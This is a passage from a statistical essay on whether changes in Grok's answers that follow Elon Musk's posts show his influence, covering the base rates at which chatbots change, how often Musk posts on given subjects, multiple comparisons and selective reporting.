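People who suspect Musk can reply that Diaconis and Mosteller's principles were not meant for a case like his, because the two statisticians applied them only after setting aside coincidences with apparent causes. The lottery winner had no influence over the draw, but Musk controls the company that writes Grok's instructions. On 10 July 2025 he also said publicly that he would change a particular answer by a set time.

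The birthday problem supports this reply. *Lecture 5* calculates that in a class of 85 people, two almost certainly share a birthday, but the chance that anybody shares yours is only about 21 per cent. Searching through an owner's opinions for one that fits a change is like looking for any shared birthday. A promise to fix one answer "in the morning" is more like naming your own birthday first, because it leaves the observer only one question and one date to check. The warnings about multiple endpoints and large numbers therefore apply much less here.

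Noticing a coincidence can also lead to a discovery. *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* argues that a sense of coincidence signals that an unknown cause may be operating. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who noticed that a doctor injured during an autopsy had developed symptoms like those of the patients in his ward. This helped lead Semmelweis to a theory of contagion. Odd resemblances are common, but that would not have been a good reason for him to ignore this one.

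But Semmelweis went on to test the idea that the resemblance gave him. He had doctors wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths on the ward fell. That fall was much better evidence that he was right than the resemblance was.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's other example is the physicist Jean Perrin, who argued that molecules are real because several methods gave suspiciously similar estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance. The agreement was persuasive because the methods were so different. The matches between Musk's statements and Grok's changes in July 2025 are not independent of one another in that way.

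The promise of 10 July still deserves more weight than a general warning about coincidence would suggest. But people might not have noticed if the answer had stayed the same, since a missed deadline is less newsworthy than a kept one. Even a promise with a deadline is weak evidence if the answer was likely to change by morning anyway, so its value depends on how often Grok's answers changed overnight when Musk had promised nothing.

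## How often chatbots change anyway

The more often a chatbot changes for other reasons, the less a change near an owner's statement proves about intent. The most detailed studies of how often chatbots change did not include Grok, but they give a rough idea of the rate for a commercial chatbot whose owner has not promised a change.

### Three changes in thirty days

The most useful measurements come from *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026). Vasilyev, an independent researcher, gave the same two lists to five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The configurations were Mistral's Vibe, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two settings for how much effort the model spends on an answer. All five ran through the ordinary consumer apps, so the test would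 detect changes to the system prompt or routing as well as to the model.

One list had 40 actions by American presidents, from Obama to Trump's second term. The chatbot scored each from -5 to +5 for its long-term effect on the country. The other list had 15 hypothetical reforms, such as abolishing the electoral college, and it scored each of these from 1 to 5. It gave a confidence rating and a comment of up to 100 characters with each score. This produced 16,500 judgments over the month.

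The answers were mostly steady. When Vasilyev ran the same list twice in a row, the two scores for a presidential action differed by about 0.3 to 0.6 points on average. They had opposite signs in fewer than 1 per cent of cases for the Claude models and almost 4 per cent for Gemini. The scores differed slightly more from one day to the next, most likely because Vasilyev reshuffled the list every day. Except at Mistral, the reshuffling seems to have changed the scores at least as much as they changed over the following 24 days. Three changes stood out from this usual variation.

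Every day Vasilyev asked the Claude models for their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days between 18 and 24 September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were 16 per cent longer, and it rated the reforms as less important and less contested. To check whether the difference in length could be chance, Vasilyev compared every possible set of six days out of the 29 with the remaining days. Of the 475,020 sets, fewer than one in 10,000 showed a difference as large as the real one. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

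**Mistral.** On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app. At first, a user would have noticed only a new name for the incognito mode. But the comments became three to four times longer, and the confidence ratings fell by about a point. The average score for presidential actions, ignoring plus and minus signs, fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Mistral's scores also moved much closer to those of the other chatbots. On five of the eight measures that Vasilyev compared, the range of daily values after the switch did not overlap with the range before it.

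Mistral moved its customers in phases from 14 September, so their accounts presumably changed on different days. Two users could therefore date the same change almost two weeks apart and each match it to a different remark.

Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral at both effort settings on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September. The average size of its scores for presidential actions fell from 2.80 to 2.04 at one setting and from 2.89 to 1.97 at the other. It gave far more zeros and used words such as "uncertain" and "contested" in about twice as many comments. Both settings changed at the same time, so the cause must have been something they shared.

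The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev went on testing Opus 5, which behaved normally for the rest of the month. Neither Opus's stated knowledge cutoff nor its published system prompt changed. Preparations for the release may have caused the odd behaviour, but the matching dates do not establish that, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

The Opus evidence also needs more care than the Sonnet evidence. Vasilyev identified Sonnet's unusual days from the model's answers about its cutoff, but he identified Opus's from the scores themselves, so testing those days against the others would have been circular. Instead he compared all nine days before the release with the 21 days from the release onwards. The nine days include four ordinary ones as well as the five unusual ones, which should weaken the result, but 11 of the 12 measures still differed at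 the usual 5 per cent level.

That is good evidence of a real change, though perhaps not as strong as it looks. The test shuffles days as if they were independent, but a chatbot's behaviour on one day probably resembles its behaviour the day before. Vasilyev also presumably thought of the release date because the episode had ended on it.

### The chance of a change near a given statement

The study covers four model lines over 30 days: Mistral, Gemini Flash, Sonnet and Opus. Opus's two settings count as one line because they behaved as one system. There were three changes in those 120 line-days, an average of one change per line every 40 days.

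Suppose that an owner makes a statement on some date, and that an observer will accept a change up to three days before or after it. The match window covers seven days. If changes come at random times, at an average rate of one per 40 days, the expected number in the window is 7/40, or 0.175. The probability of no change at all is then exp(-0.175), about 0.84, so the probability of at least one is:

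1 - exp(-7/40) ≈ 0.16

About one statement in six would have a change close to it even if the owner had no influence over the chatbot.

Even if an ordered change always fell inside the window, the likelihood ratio could be no more than 1/0.16, or about 6. With prior odds of 1 to 4, that gives odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a 61 per cent probability that the change was ordered. From the same prior odds, an accuser would need a ratio of 36 to be 90 per cent sure. The real ratio would be lower than 6, because the 16 per cent covers only changes unconnected with the statement and leaves out those made by employees who act on a remark without being asked.

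The figure depends on what the observer counts as a change:

| What counts as a change | Number in 120 line-days | Chance of one within three days either side |
|---|---|---|
| The start of each episode | 3 | 16% |
| The start and the final end of each episode | 5 | 25% |
| Every switch from one day to the next | 11 | 47% |
| The start of an episode that moved the scores of presidential actions | 2 | 11% |

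There is a good case for counting the end of an episode as a change too. Someone who first used Opus on 21 September and came back on the 23rd would have seen its judgments become much stronger, and would have had no reason to think an episode had ended. Mistral's change did not end within the month, but the other two did, so counting ends raises the total from three changes to five.

The 47 per cent is too high because it is based on evenly spread changes, and the actual changes were clustered. Sonnet and Opus both went back to normal for a day or so and then changed again, which added six switches, all close to other changes. Counting the days within three days of a switch gives 34 of the 120, or 28 per cent. Counting only from the starts and final ends gives the same 34 days.

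Bursts of updates have the same effect on a larger scale. When a fixed number of changes are bunched together, a randomly chosen date is less likely to be near one, because many dates fall in the quiet periods, but a date inside a burst is much more likely to be. All three of Vasilyev's episodes began between 15 and 27 September. A study of the last two weeks alone would probably have found nothing, while a study of the middle two weeks of September would have suggested that chatbots change constantly. An owner who talks about his chatbot mostly when the company is busy updating it will get many more matches than the average rate of change implies.

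Sonnet's scores for the presidential actions barely moved, so its episode drops out if we count only changes in political judgments. That leaves two changes, or one per 60 days, and lowers the chance to 11 per cent.

Opus's change belongs in that count, even though Vasilyev describes it as a move toward neutrality. The chatbots normally gave Obama's and Biden's actions positive scores on average and Trump's negative ones. When Opus's scores moved toward zero, it became less critical of Trump and less favourable to Obama, and both are moves to the right. If Anthropic's chief executive had complained on 14 September that Claude was too hard on Trump, the next day's answers would have looked like obedience, and the answers a week later would have looked like a retreat.

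Accidental matches are less likely if the change must also go the way the owner wanted. If unprompted changes go left and right equally often, the chance falls from 11 per cent to about 6. Vasilyev reports no line that switched sides altogether in 120 line-days, but at the usual 95 per cent level the true rate could still be as high as one switch every 40 line-days.

The window should often be shorter. A complaint can't cause a change that came before it, so the observer should count only the day of the complaint and the three days after. Over those four days, the chance of a coincidental change falls to about 10 per cent. If the owner promises to change something by the next morning, the window is a single day and the chance is only about 2.5 per cent, which would allow a likelihood ratio of up to 40. A specific promise can therefore be strong evidence, if the chatbot was changing at the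 ordinary rate when the owner made it.

All these figures rest on only three observed changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one change in about 190 days to one in 14, and the 16 per cent could be anywhere from 4 to 40. Vasilyev also acknowledges that smaller changes may have gone unnoticed. The calculation shows the rough size of the problem but shouldn't be treated as a measured property of chatbots in general, let alone of Grok.

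### What longer studies found

A longer study found a similar rate, though that rate is also uncertain. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Nine were available through developer interfaces, and the researchers made the other three by adding a search tool to some of those nine. They converted the answers into numbers, much as Kröger and Barkett did, and measured how far each answer was from the model's average answer to the same question. A lasting jump in this distance, which they called a step, suggests that something about the system changed.

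The researchers found abrupt changes on three dates. The one on 2 October appeared only in GPT-4o and clearly came from a change of version. They had requested the model by its general name, and OpenAI redirected that name from the May version to the August version at that time.

The step on 3 September appeared in several Claude and GPT models, but not in Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. It affected questions about predictions and exit polls much more than questions about how elections work. These models had no internet access, so they can't have been reacting to the news. Cen and colleagues could not explain this step or another on 24 September.

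Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals and would be unlikely to alter several models on the same day by coincidence. The researchers had also requested Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by fixed version, which should rule out a silent replacement. Something may have changed in the study's own software. The researchers switched to a different version of a Perplexity model on 3 September, so at least one part of their set-up did change that day. That switch wouldn't by itself alter Claude's answers, and the researchers don't suggest it as the cause. But an apparent change in a chatbot can come from the measurement, and an observer who had found this step in Claude alone might well have looked for something Anthropic's leaders had said to explain it.

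GPT-4o had two steps in 113 days, on 3 September and 2 October. The same formula gives about a 12 per cent chance of a step within three days of a given date. If the study's own software caused the September step, the chance is about 6 per cent. These figures may be low for a consumer chatbot, because developer interfaces bypass the instructions and filters that a company adds to its own app.

These figures may also overstate how often slant changes, because a real change in a chatbot's answers can be politically trivial. When Cen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how men and women would vote, before 3 September it typically answered that nobody could predict this accurately. After that date, it typically apologised first and then gave much the same answer. The researchers could detect the difference because it persisted across many questions, but it was not a change in political slant.

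In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right and hedged more over time. The shifts often coincided with new releases.

So chatbots that Musk doesn't own were moving in the direction he wants for Grok. A small rightward move in Grok over several months would be weak evidence of his influence, at least until somebody compared it with the other chatbots over the same period. But such a small drift can't explain an answer that reversed overnight. Weekly testing also can't show which day a change happened, so it is poorly suited to judging whether a change followed a statement within two or three days.

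Some changes don't last long enough for most studies to catch. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes AI Watchman, a system that asks chatbots about hundreds of sensitive topics every week. In September 2025 it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion, and a week later the rate was back to normal. Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication at the time. Metaxa and Engler suggest such changes may reflect a company's internal policy decisions, but say the data can't prove it. A system that follows hundreds of topics will also sometimes record a jump in one of them by chance.

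Testing only twice gives the least information about timing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 two months apart under the same name in OpenAI's developer interface. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. Something changed in those two months, but an owner who comments on his chatbot every week would have made eight or nine statements by then, and two tests can't show which of them was closest to the change.

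### What the prompt records add

Company records of system prompts look like a better source for the rate, because each revision has a date. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collects 407 prompts, most of them leaked. Its best-dated material is Anthropic's archive, which ran from July 2024 to May 2026 and contained 12 dated prompts for the Sonnet models and nine for the Opus models. That makes 11 revisions for Sonnet and eight for Opus in at most 685 days, an average of at least one every 62 days for Sonnet and every 86 days for Opus. The chance of a revision within three days of a given date is therefore about 11 per cent for Sonnet and 8 per cent for Opus.

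These revisions were substantial, on average adding and removing about 1,300 words for Sonnet and 1,400 for Opus, in prompts of roughly 3,000 words. Many probably came with a new model, so adding these rates to the rate at which models change would count some changes twice. But Anthropic also edits prompts between releases. Willison notes that on 19 November 2025 it added a passage to the prompts of two existing models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, saying that Claude need not apologise to users who insult it. That counts as a prompt revision but has no obvious bearing on politics.

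Patsakis and colleagues also found that successive leaked prompts differed by an average of 1,940 words for Grok and 9,632 for ChatGPT. These figures don't measure how often the companies changed their prompts, because the leaks are incomplete and several versions may have come between one leak and the next. Some leaks may also be partial or reconstructed. For Claude, which has both leaked and official records, the leaked series showed more than ten times as much change per step as the official one. Patsakis and colleagues therefore warn against reading a series of leaks as a history of the deployed prompt.

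The official record, by contrast, leaves a lot out. In five cases, Patsakis and colleagues could compare Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked version for the same model. The published prompts averaged about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200, with most of the extra text describing tools. If the leaks are roughly accurate, Anthropic could rewrite most of a model's prompt without changing the published text. Such changes could affect political slant, because the description of a search tool can affect which sources the model uses.

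Chatbots may also receive text that does not appear in any published prompt. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's developer interface. It answered correctly although he had not supplied the date, and he inferred that OpenAI was adding hidden instructions. Researchers who use such an interface may therefore be wrong to believe that they control the whole prompt.

An unchanged published prompt is weak evidence that a chatbot didn't change. Anthropic's archive lists only one version of the Opus 5 prompt, dated 24 July 2026, so it gives no sign of the change Vasilyev found in Opus in September.

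### How often Grok changes

xAI began to publish Grok's prompts only after an unauthorised edit on 14 May 2025 led to the "white genocide" replies, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports. The record therefore can't supply a rate for the period before that. It lives in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where each saved change, or commit, carries a date. According to xAI, the repository covers the Grok chat assistant and the bot that answers on X. Those are two services, so an edit may affect one and not the other.

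The number of commits per day is an imperfect measure of how often a chatbot's slant changes. Staff update the repository by hand and have missed at least one change, so a commit's date may not be when users began to get the new version. Many commits also have nothing to do with slant. In one of the edits that Willison described on 15 July 2025, xAI told Grok to form its views independently of Musk's. In another, it addressed questions about Grok's surname, which had led Grok to search the web and find the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI later added three words to that second instruction. An automatic count would treat all three edits alike.

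Counting product announcements exaggerates the rate even more. The list on xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page shows three announcements between 28 and 31 July 2026 and three more between 7 and 12 August, so every day from 25 July to 15 August was within three days of one. But the announcements included an image generator, a video model and a tool for making websites, and only Grok 4.6, on 12 August, was a new version of the main model. If the observer counts only that release, the number of matching days falls from 22 to seven.

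In July 2025, however, xAI was changing Grok's main behaviour every day or two. Its prompt edits, the faulty code update and the release of Grok 4 fell on 6, 7, 9, 11 and 12 July, and by the 15th xAI had also made the edits that Willison described. Musk could have made his announcement on any day from 4 to 11 July, and somebody could have correctly written that Grok changed within the next two days.

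This burst of changes isn't a clean base rate, because a base rate should measure how often Grok would have changed without Musk's orders. If he ordered most of these changes, counting them as background would hide the influence the observer is trying to detect. Some of them clearly had another cause, since xAI faced a public scandal over the posts of 8 July and would have had to act whatever Musk said.

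How much Musk's promise of 10 July to fix an answer by morning proves depends heavily on the rate of change used. At Vasilyev's rate of one change per 40 days, the likelihood ratio could be as high as 40. But leaving out 11 July itself, xAI made documented changes on five of the other nine days from 6 to 15 July. If any change to Grok would have kept the promise, and Musk caused none of the changes on those five days, the ratio could be at most 9/5, or 1.8.

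Neither figure is right for this case. Most changes to Grok would not have altered its answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization, so 1.8 is too low a ceiling. But Grok was far less stable that week than Vasilyev's chatbots, so 40 is probably too high. We would need to know how often that particular answer changed from one day to the next, but Grok 4 had been out for only a day when Musk made the promise, so there was hardly any time to measure it.

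## How many matches were possible, and which were reported

If an observer starts from an owner's statement and waits for the chatbot to change, the chance of a coincidental match depends on how often chatbots change. But many reports about Grok begin when a user notices an odd answer and somebody looks back through Musk's posts for one that fits. The chance that a fitting post existed anyway depends on how often Musk posts about the subject.

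### How often Musk posts

The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's online posts show him increasingly focused on race and whiteness* (2026) analyses 65,918 posts from Musk's X account between January 2023 and mid-April 2026, or about 55 a day. Nearly half were replies to other users. His rate of posting varies. Semafor's *Elon Musk's 'xeet' count dropped off* (2025) reports an average of 40 posts a day in April 2025, down from 68 over the previous six months. If he kept to the April rate in May, anyone searching for a match in the three days before Grok's "white genocide" replies had about 120 posts to check.

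Most of those posts would have been irrelevant, so how often he posted on the particular subject matters more. The Washington Post found that he posted about race some 850 times between October 2025 and mid-April 2026, or more than four times a day on average. Those posts made up 6 per cent of his total, nearly triple the rate of the previous two years.

That count is rough. An AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified the posts, and a manual check of 400 found it 93 per cent accurate. If those 400 were a random sample, a program that labelled no posts as being about race would have been right about 94 per cent of the time, so the accuracy figure is weak support for the count. Still, more than half of the 850 posts used the word "white", so race was clearly a frequent subject.

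Musk writes about the media roughly as often. In *Cutting out the middleman?*, Peña Alonso, Meso Ayerdi and colleagues (2026) studied 2,906 of his posts from the 77 days between the 2024 presidential election and Donald Trump's inauguration. They found 500 about journalism, media organisations or platforms, of which 296 alleged bias or a lack of credibility, almost four a day. The true rate was probably higher, because their collection has only 38 posts a day and Semafor counted 68 a day over a period that includes theirs. They describe collecting original posts, quotes and reposts, so the missing posts may be replies.

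The nearest thing to a count of Musk's posts on immigration is in The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk trains his political chaos machine on the U.K*, which reports that he posted about British politics and culture wars more than 160 times in June 2026, a month of anti-immigration riots in Belfast, and a few dozen times in July. The New Arab's *Musk reinvents himself as a ’moderate’ but his X posts disagree* gives no count, but it quotes his posts about migrants and Europe from January and August 2025 and from February and July 2026. These examples show how easily a writer can find a post on one of his favourite themes from almost any period.

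None of these counts lists South Africa separately, but it was already an old theme for Musk by the time of Grok's replies in May 2025. Fifteen months earlier, when Musk accused a South African politician of calling for the genocide of white people, Laurence (2024) remarked that it was not the first time Musk had attacked him and probably would not be the last.

### The chance that a fitting post already exists

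Suppose that statements on a subject come at random, at an average rate of r a day, and that the observer looks back w days from a change. Divide the w days into n very short intervals. Each one contains a statement with a probability of about rw/n, so the probability that none of them does is (1 - rw/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(-rw). The probability of at least one statement is therefore:

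1 - exp(-rw)

If the observer looks back three days and the owner makes a matching statement once every 10 days on average, rw is 0.3 and the probability is 26 per cent. If the owner makes one every 100 days, rw is 0.03 and the probability is 3 per cent.

The likelihood ratio is highest if every ordered change follows a matching statement within three days. It is then 1/0.26, or about 4, for a statement made every 10 days, and 34 for one made every 100 days. If the prior odds of an order are 1 to 4, a match with the common statement raises the probability of an order to at most about 49 per cent, and a match with the rare one raises it to at most about 89 per cent.

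Musk's posts about race are far more frequent than either, at more than four a day. At that rate, the formula makes a three-day gap practically impossible, but it assumes that the posts are spread at random. Random spacing would have left about three days out of 197 without a post about race, and The Washington Post found 31. The posts therefore come in bunches, which leaves longer gaps, and a change that falls in a gap has no match.

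Even if the 31 quiet days had all come in a single run, that run would have contained only 29 of the 195 possible three-day periods. At least 85 per cent of the periods therefore included a post about race, so the likelihood ratio for such a match can't be more than about 1.2. A reporter who wrote that Grok's answers on race changed "within three days of a post by Musk about race" would have told readers almost nothing about intent.

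The calculation for the "white genocide" replies is rougher. If posts about race made up about 2 per cent of the total in the spring of 2025, as "nearly triple" implies, then 40 posts a day included about 0.8 on race, and the chance of at least one in three days was about 91 per cent. The chance of at least one post on South Africa in three days would be 21 per cent if a tenth of the posts on race concerned that country, and 70 per cent if half did. The higher figure is more plausible for that month, because Czopek noted that Musk was pushing the claim around that time.

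The observer should use the rate from the weeks around the change, because a long-term average can be badly wrong. Musk posted about Britain more than five times a day in June 2026. If "a few dozen" in July means 36, the rate fell to a little over one a day within weeks. His interests also shift over the years. In November 2021, a third of his posts mentioned Tesla or SpaceX, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Elon Musk's X feed becomes megaphone for his far-right politics*, and by 2024 the share about Tesla had fallen by more than half.

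Promises to change one named answer by a set time are much rarer than posts about race, which is another reason to give "Will fix in the morning" more weight than complaints about the media. But not every promise is informative. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records Musk saying that X's recommendation algorithm, the program that chooses which posts users see, would be updated "every 24 to 48 hours". If he made the same promise about Grok, any change in its slant would fall within two days of a promised update, so a close match in time would not be informative.

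### Choices that make a match easier to find

The formula assumes that the observer chose a window and a subject in advance. Someone who chooses them afterwards can turn an unlikely match into a likely one without noticing.

If an owner makes a certain statement every 10 days on average, the chance that at least one instance falls in the day before a change is 10 per cent. The chance rises to 50 per cent over a week, 75 per cent over two weeks and 95 per cent over 30 days. Musk's complaint about political violence came 19 days before the July prompt edit. Anyone who accepts a gap that long should accept it for his other complaints too, and most of the subjects he regularly raises would then have a match.

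The chance of a coincidental match rises from 26 to 45 per cent if the observer accepts a statement up to three days after the change as well as up to three days before it. A later statement can be useful evidence if the owner admits something in it, but counting it for its timing alone makes a coincidental match more likely.

Results can depend on how researchers divide up time. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), for example, tested whether right-leaning, left-leaning and neutral posts on X gained or lost views between June and October 2024. With the data grouped by day, views of left-leaning posts declined slightly and views of neutral posts rose slightly. The p-values were 0.030 and 0.032, meaning that random variation alone would produce trends that strong about 3 per cent of the time. Many researchers would count both as findings. With the data grouped into three-day or seven-day periods,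 both trends disappeared, while the growth in views of right-leaning posts appeared in all three groupings. A researcher who tried only the daily grouping could have reported three trends instead of one. A match between a statement and a change should also be tested at several window lengths, and one that appears at only one length is probably luck.

The breadth of the subject matters even more than the window. Peña Alonso and colleagues sorted Musk's posts about the media by theme and counted the organisations he mentioned, so we can use the formula to see how the result changes as an observer becomes stricter about what counts as a match. The last column assumes that the posts came at random times and that each mention of the newspaper was in a separate post.

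| What counts as a matching post | Number in 77 days | Chance of one in the preceding three days |
|---|---|---|
| Any post about the media | 500 | over 99.9% |
| Alleges media bias or lack of credibility | 296 | over 99.9% |
| Discusses technology or AI in the future of communication | 26 | 64% |
| Calls for reform of the media | 17 | 48% |
| Mentions The New York Times | 11 | 35% |

In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. At the rate in the second row, Musk would have made a matching complaint close to whatever day xAI had picked. If the instruction had instead told Grok to distrust one particular newspaper, and Musk had attacked that newspaper two days before, the match would have been better evidence, though at 35 per cent it would still have been weak. Even the narrower subjects in the table come up often, because Musk posts so much about the media.

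Finally, the observer chooses which answer counts as the changed one. When Musk praised Grok 4.20 for denying that America is on stolen land, the news site Dagens reported that Grok had given a different answer when asked separately. It said the country was "indeed largely built on" land that Indigenous peoples had inhabited and controlled, much of which many historians describe as acquired through theft, coercion or broken treaties. The answers may differ because the question was worded differently or because the second came from another version of Grok. Either way, a writer could use the first answer to show that Grok had moved toward Musk, or the second to show that it hadn't.

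People can also disagree about what a single answer says. One of Musk's screenshots showed an answer from Claude. Fox News described it as a yes, while Dagens reported that Claude called the matter a "contested question" and outlined arguments on both sides. If one report had come out before a change and the other after it, readers would have seen a shift even though Claude's words were the same.

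### Many comparisons and one match

Each of these choices adds comparisons, and each comparison is another chance of a lucky match. If the probability of a lucky match is p in each of m independent comparisons, the probability that none of them matches is (1 - p)^m. The probability of at least one is therefore:

1 - (1 - p)^m

Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate because it applies to the whole family of comparisons. With p at 3 per cent and 10 comparisons, it is 26 per cent. A single subject that comes up every 10 days gives the same figure, because ten subjects that each come up every 100 days together produce a statement every 10 days. An observer who would have counted a remark about immigration, gender, crime, fertility, the media or any of several other subjects as a match can't use the 3 per cent figure, which applies to a single subject.

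Counting m is difficult, as it is with Diaconis and Mosteller's multiple endpoints. The count should include every comparison the observer would have accepted, even those nobody made because an earlier one had already matched.

The formula also requires the comparisons to be independent, which windows of different lengths are not. Suppose an observer looks back one day, then three, then seven, for a statement that comes every 10 days on average. The separate chances of a match are 10, 26 and 50 per cent. The formula would put the chance of at least one match at 67 per cent, which is too high. The true chance is 50 per cent, because any statement that falls within one or three days also falls within seven.

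Overlapping search windows can also make a pattern look more impressive than it is. xAI edited its prompt on 6 and 11 July 2025. An observer who looks back seven days from each edit will search 4 and 5 July twice, so Musk's announcement of 4 July will match both edits. For a statement that comes every 10 days on average, this two-day overlap lowers the chance of finding at least one match by luck from 75 to 70 per cent, but raises the chance that both edits have a match from 25 to 31 per cent. People who see two matches tend to treat the second as confirmation.

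However much the comparisons overlap, the chance of at least one lucky match can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. For ten comparisons at 3 per cent each, that limit is 30 per cent, barely above the 26 per cent for independent comparisons. For long windows, the sum often exceeds 100 per cent, which makes it useless as a limit. Researchers then do better to shuffle the dates and count how many matches appear by luck.

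### Which matches reach the public

All of this assumes that the observer can see the comparisons that failed. Readers of news stories usually see only the match that somebody found interesting enough to publish, out of a very large number of possible comparisons.

One sample in *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the chatbot in conversations on X, included 69,157 different posts on which at least one user had called on Grok. If one in a thousand of those posts led to a reply that struck somebody as slanted, there would be about 69 such replies. If each had a 3 per cent chance of following a suitable remark by Musk within three days, about two would do so by chance. At 26 per cent, about 18 would. A reader who sees only a screenshot and a date can't easily tell a single odd reply from a change of slant.

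Reporters then select further, because a promise that led to nothing is less newsworthy than one that came true. People may not even notice a change with no matching remark as an event, because they have no reason to ask who caused it.

Selective reporting can make coincidences look like evidence of intent. In an invented example, a chatbot's slant changes 100 times, never on its owner's orders. The owner makes a matching statement every 10 days on average, so 26 of the changes happen to follow one within three days. If journalists report half of those 26 changes but only one in 37 of the other 74, then 13 of the 15 reported changes follow a statement within three days.

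| | All changes | Share that journalists report | Reported changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching statement in the preceding three days | 26 | 1 in 2 | 13 |
| No such statement | 74 | 1 in 37 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | | 15 |
| Changes with a match | 26% | | 87% |

Someone who collected every published story would find that 13 out of 15 changes followed a statement by the owner. This looks like overwhelming evidence of the owner's influence, even though every story was accurate and the owner had nothing to do with any of the changes.

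Suppose that the owner did order 20 of the 100 changes, and that each of those followed one of his statements. About 26 per cent of the other 80 would still match by chance, so about 41 of the 100 changes would have a match. If reporting habits stayed the same, about 93 per cent of the published changes would have one. In the full record, the owner's orders raise the share of matches from 26 to 41 per cent, which is easy to see. In the published stories, they raise it from 87 to 93 per cent, which nobody could detect with 15 or 20 cases. Collecting more newspaper articles therefore doesn't help much.

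The invented reporting rates are extreme, and milder ones would distort the odds less. The odds of a match among reported changes equal the odds among all changes multiplied by how many times more likely a matched change is to be reported than an unmatched one. Here that is 26/74 × 18.5 = 6.5, or the 13 to 2 in the table. A reader who knew the multiplier could divide it out, but estimating it would require records of the changes newspapers chose not to report, which they don't keep.

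### When Grok embarrasses Musk

The public record contains cases that go against the pattern. In November 2026 Musk replied to a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade, and asked Grok whether the meme's claims were true. Another user then asked Grok to confirm that Musk was replying to a Nazi account. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Grok answered "Yes" and quoted several of the account's posts. In another reply, Grok added that Musk had responded to and reposted the account several times before.

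But when Musk had asked about the meme, Grok had called it "mostly accurate". So in the same thread, Grok gave different people one answer that suited its owner and another that embarrassed him, both on the same subject. Landymore based his headline on the embarrassing answer, but a writer looking for signs of Musk's control could have written an equally accurate headline about the other. Neither answer shows that Grok had changed, because nobody had asked it the same questions a week earlier.

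*@GrokSet* (2026), a paper about a collection of public conversations with Grok, includes another example. A user asked why X had restricted accounts that supported an opposition boycott in Turkey, and then whether X was against freedom. Grok answered that the company's compliance with Turkish law "aligns with Erdogan's censorship goals, despite Musk's free speech stance", and that Musk was balancing principles with business interests. The user's leading question may have affected the answer, but it is hard to imagine Musk choosing those words.

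These cases complicate the claim about selective reporting, since journalists evidently like to report that Grok has contradicted its owner. Gizmodo also reported that Grok repeated its answer about political violence after Musk had called it false. But such articles usually treat the contradiction as a curiosity. People who list the times Grok's answers matched Musk's wishes seldom also list these contradictions and the roughly one third of answers that moved left in the Times study.

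Grok's insults also show less about Musk's intentions than they seem to. An owner can order changes on a few subjects and leave the rest alone, or try to change an answer and fail. The insults are good evidence against the idea that Musk controls every reply, but few of his critics believe that. For a given change, the relevant counterexamples are cases where Musk complained about an answer or promised to change it, and the answer stayed the same.

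### A test that included the failures

Koch and Posztos avoided much of the selection problem when they compared Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans in Musk-backed races with those of other Republicans. They chose politicians by the spending on their races, not by whether their biographies looked slanted. The 27 Musk-backed politicians came from federal spending records for 2024 and 2026, and the other 31 came from races that had attracted at least $1 million of other outside money. Biographies that showed no special treatment therefore counted as much as those that did.

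The comparison used a snapshot from 8 November 2026, five days after the midterm elections. Relative to Wikipedia, biographies in the Musk-backed races had moved 0.016 further to the right on the paper's scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.039 to 0.072. The data are therefore consistent with no favouritism, slight favouritism, or a slight effect in the opposite direction. Grokipedia was also no more likely to edit the Musk-backed Republicans' articles during the campaign. It edited 22 per cent of them, compared with 26 per cent of those in the comparison group.

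The test could have missed a moderate effect. Republicans without Musk's money typically shifted by 0.144, and the top of the interval is half of that, so Koch and Posztos claim only to have ruled out an extra shift larger than half the usual one. With so few politicians, the interval would have excluded zero only if the difference had reached about 0.056, more than a third of the usual shift. They also chose the spending thresholds that defined the two groups, though this gave them much less freedom than picking individual biographies would have.

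The result is some indirect evidence about a chatbot. xAI's model writes Grokipedia, so if xAI had trained it to strongly favour Musk's candidates, some of that bias would probably have appeared in the biographies. But xAI could steer the chatbot through its system prompt without affecting the encyclopedia articles. A chatbot also answers a particular user, who may press it to take sides, whereas a biography is a long text that nobody requested in a particular tone.

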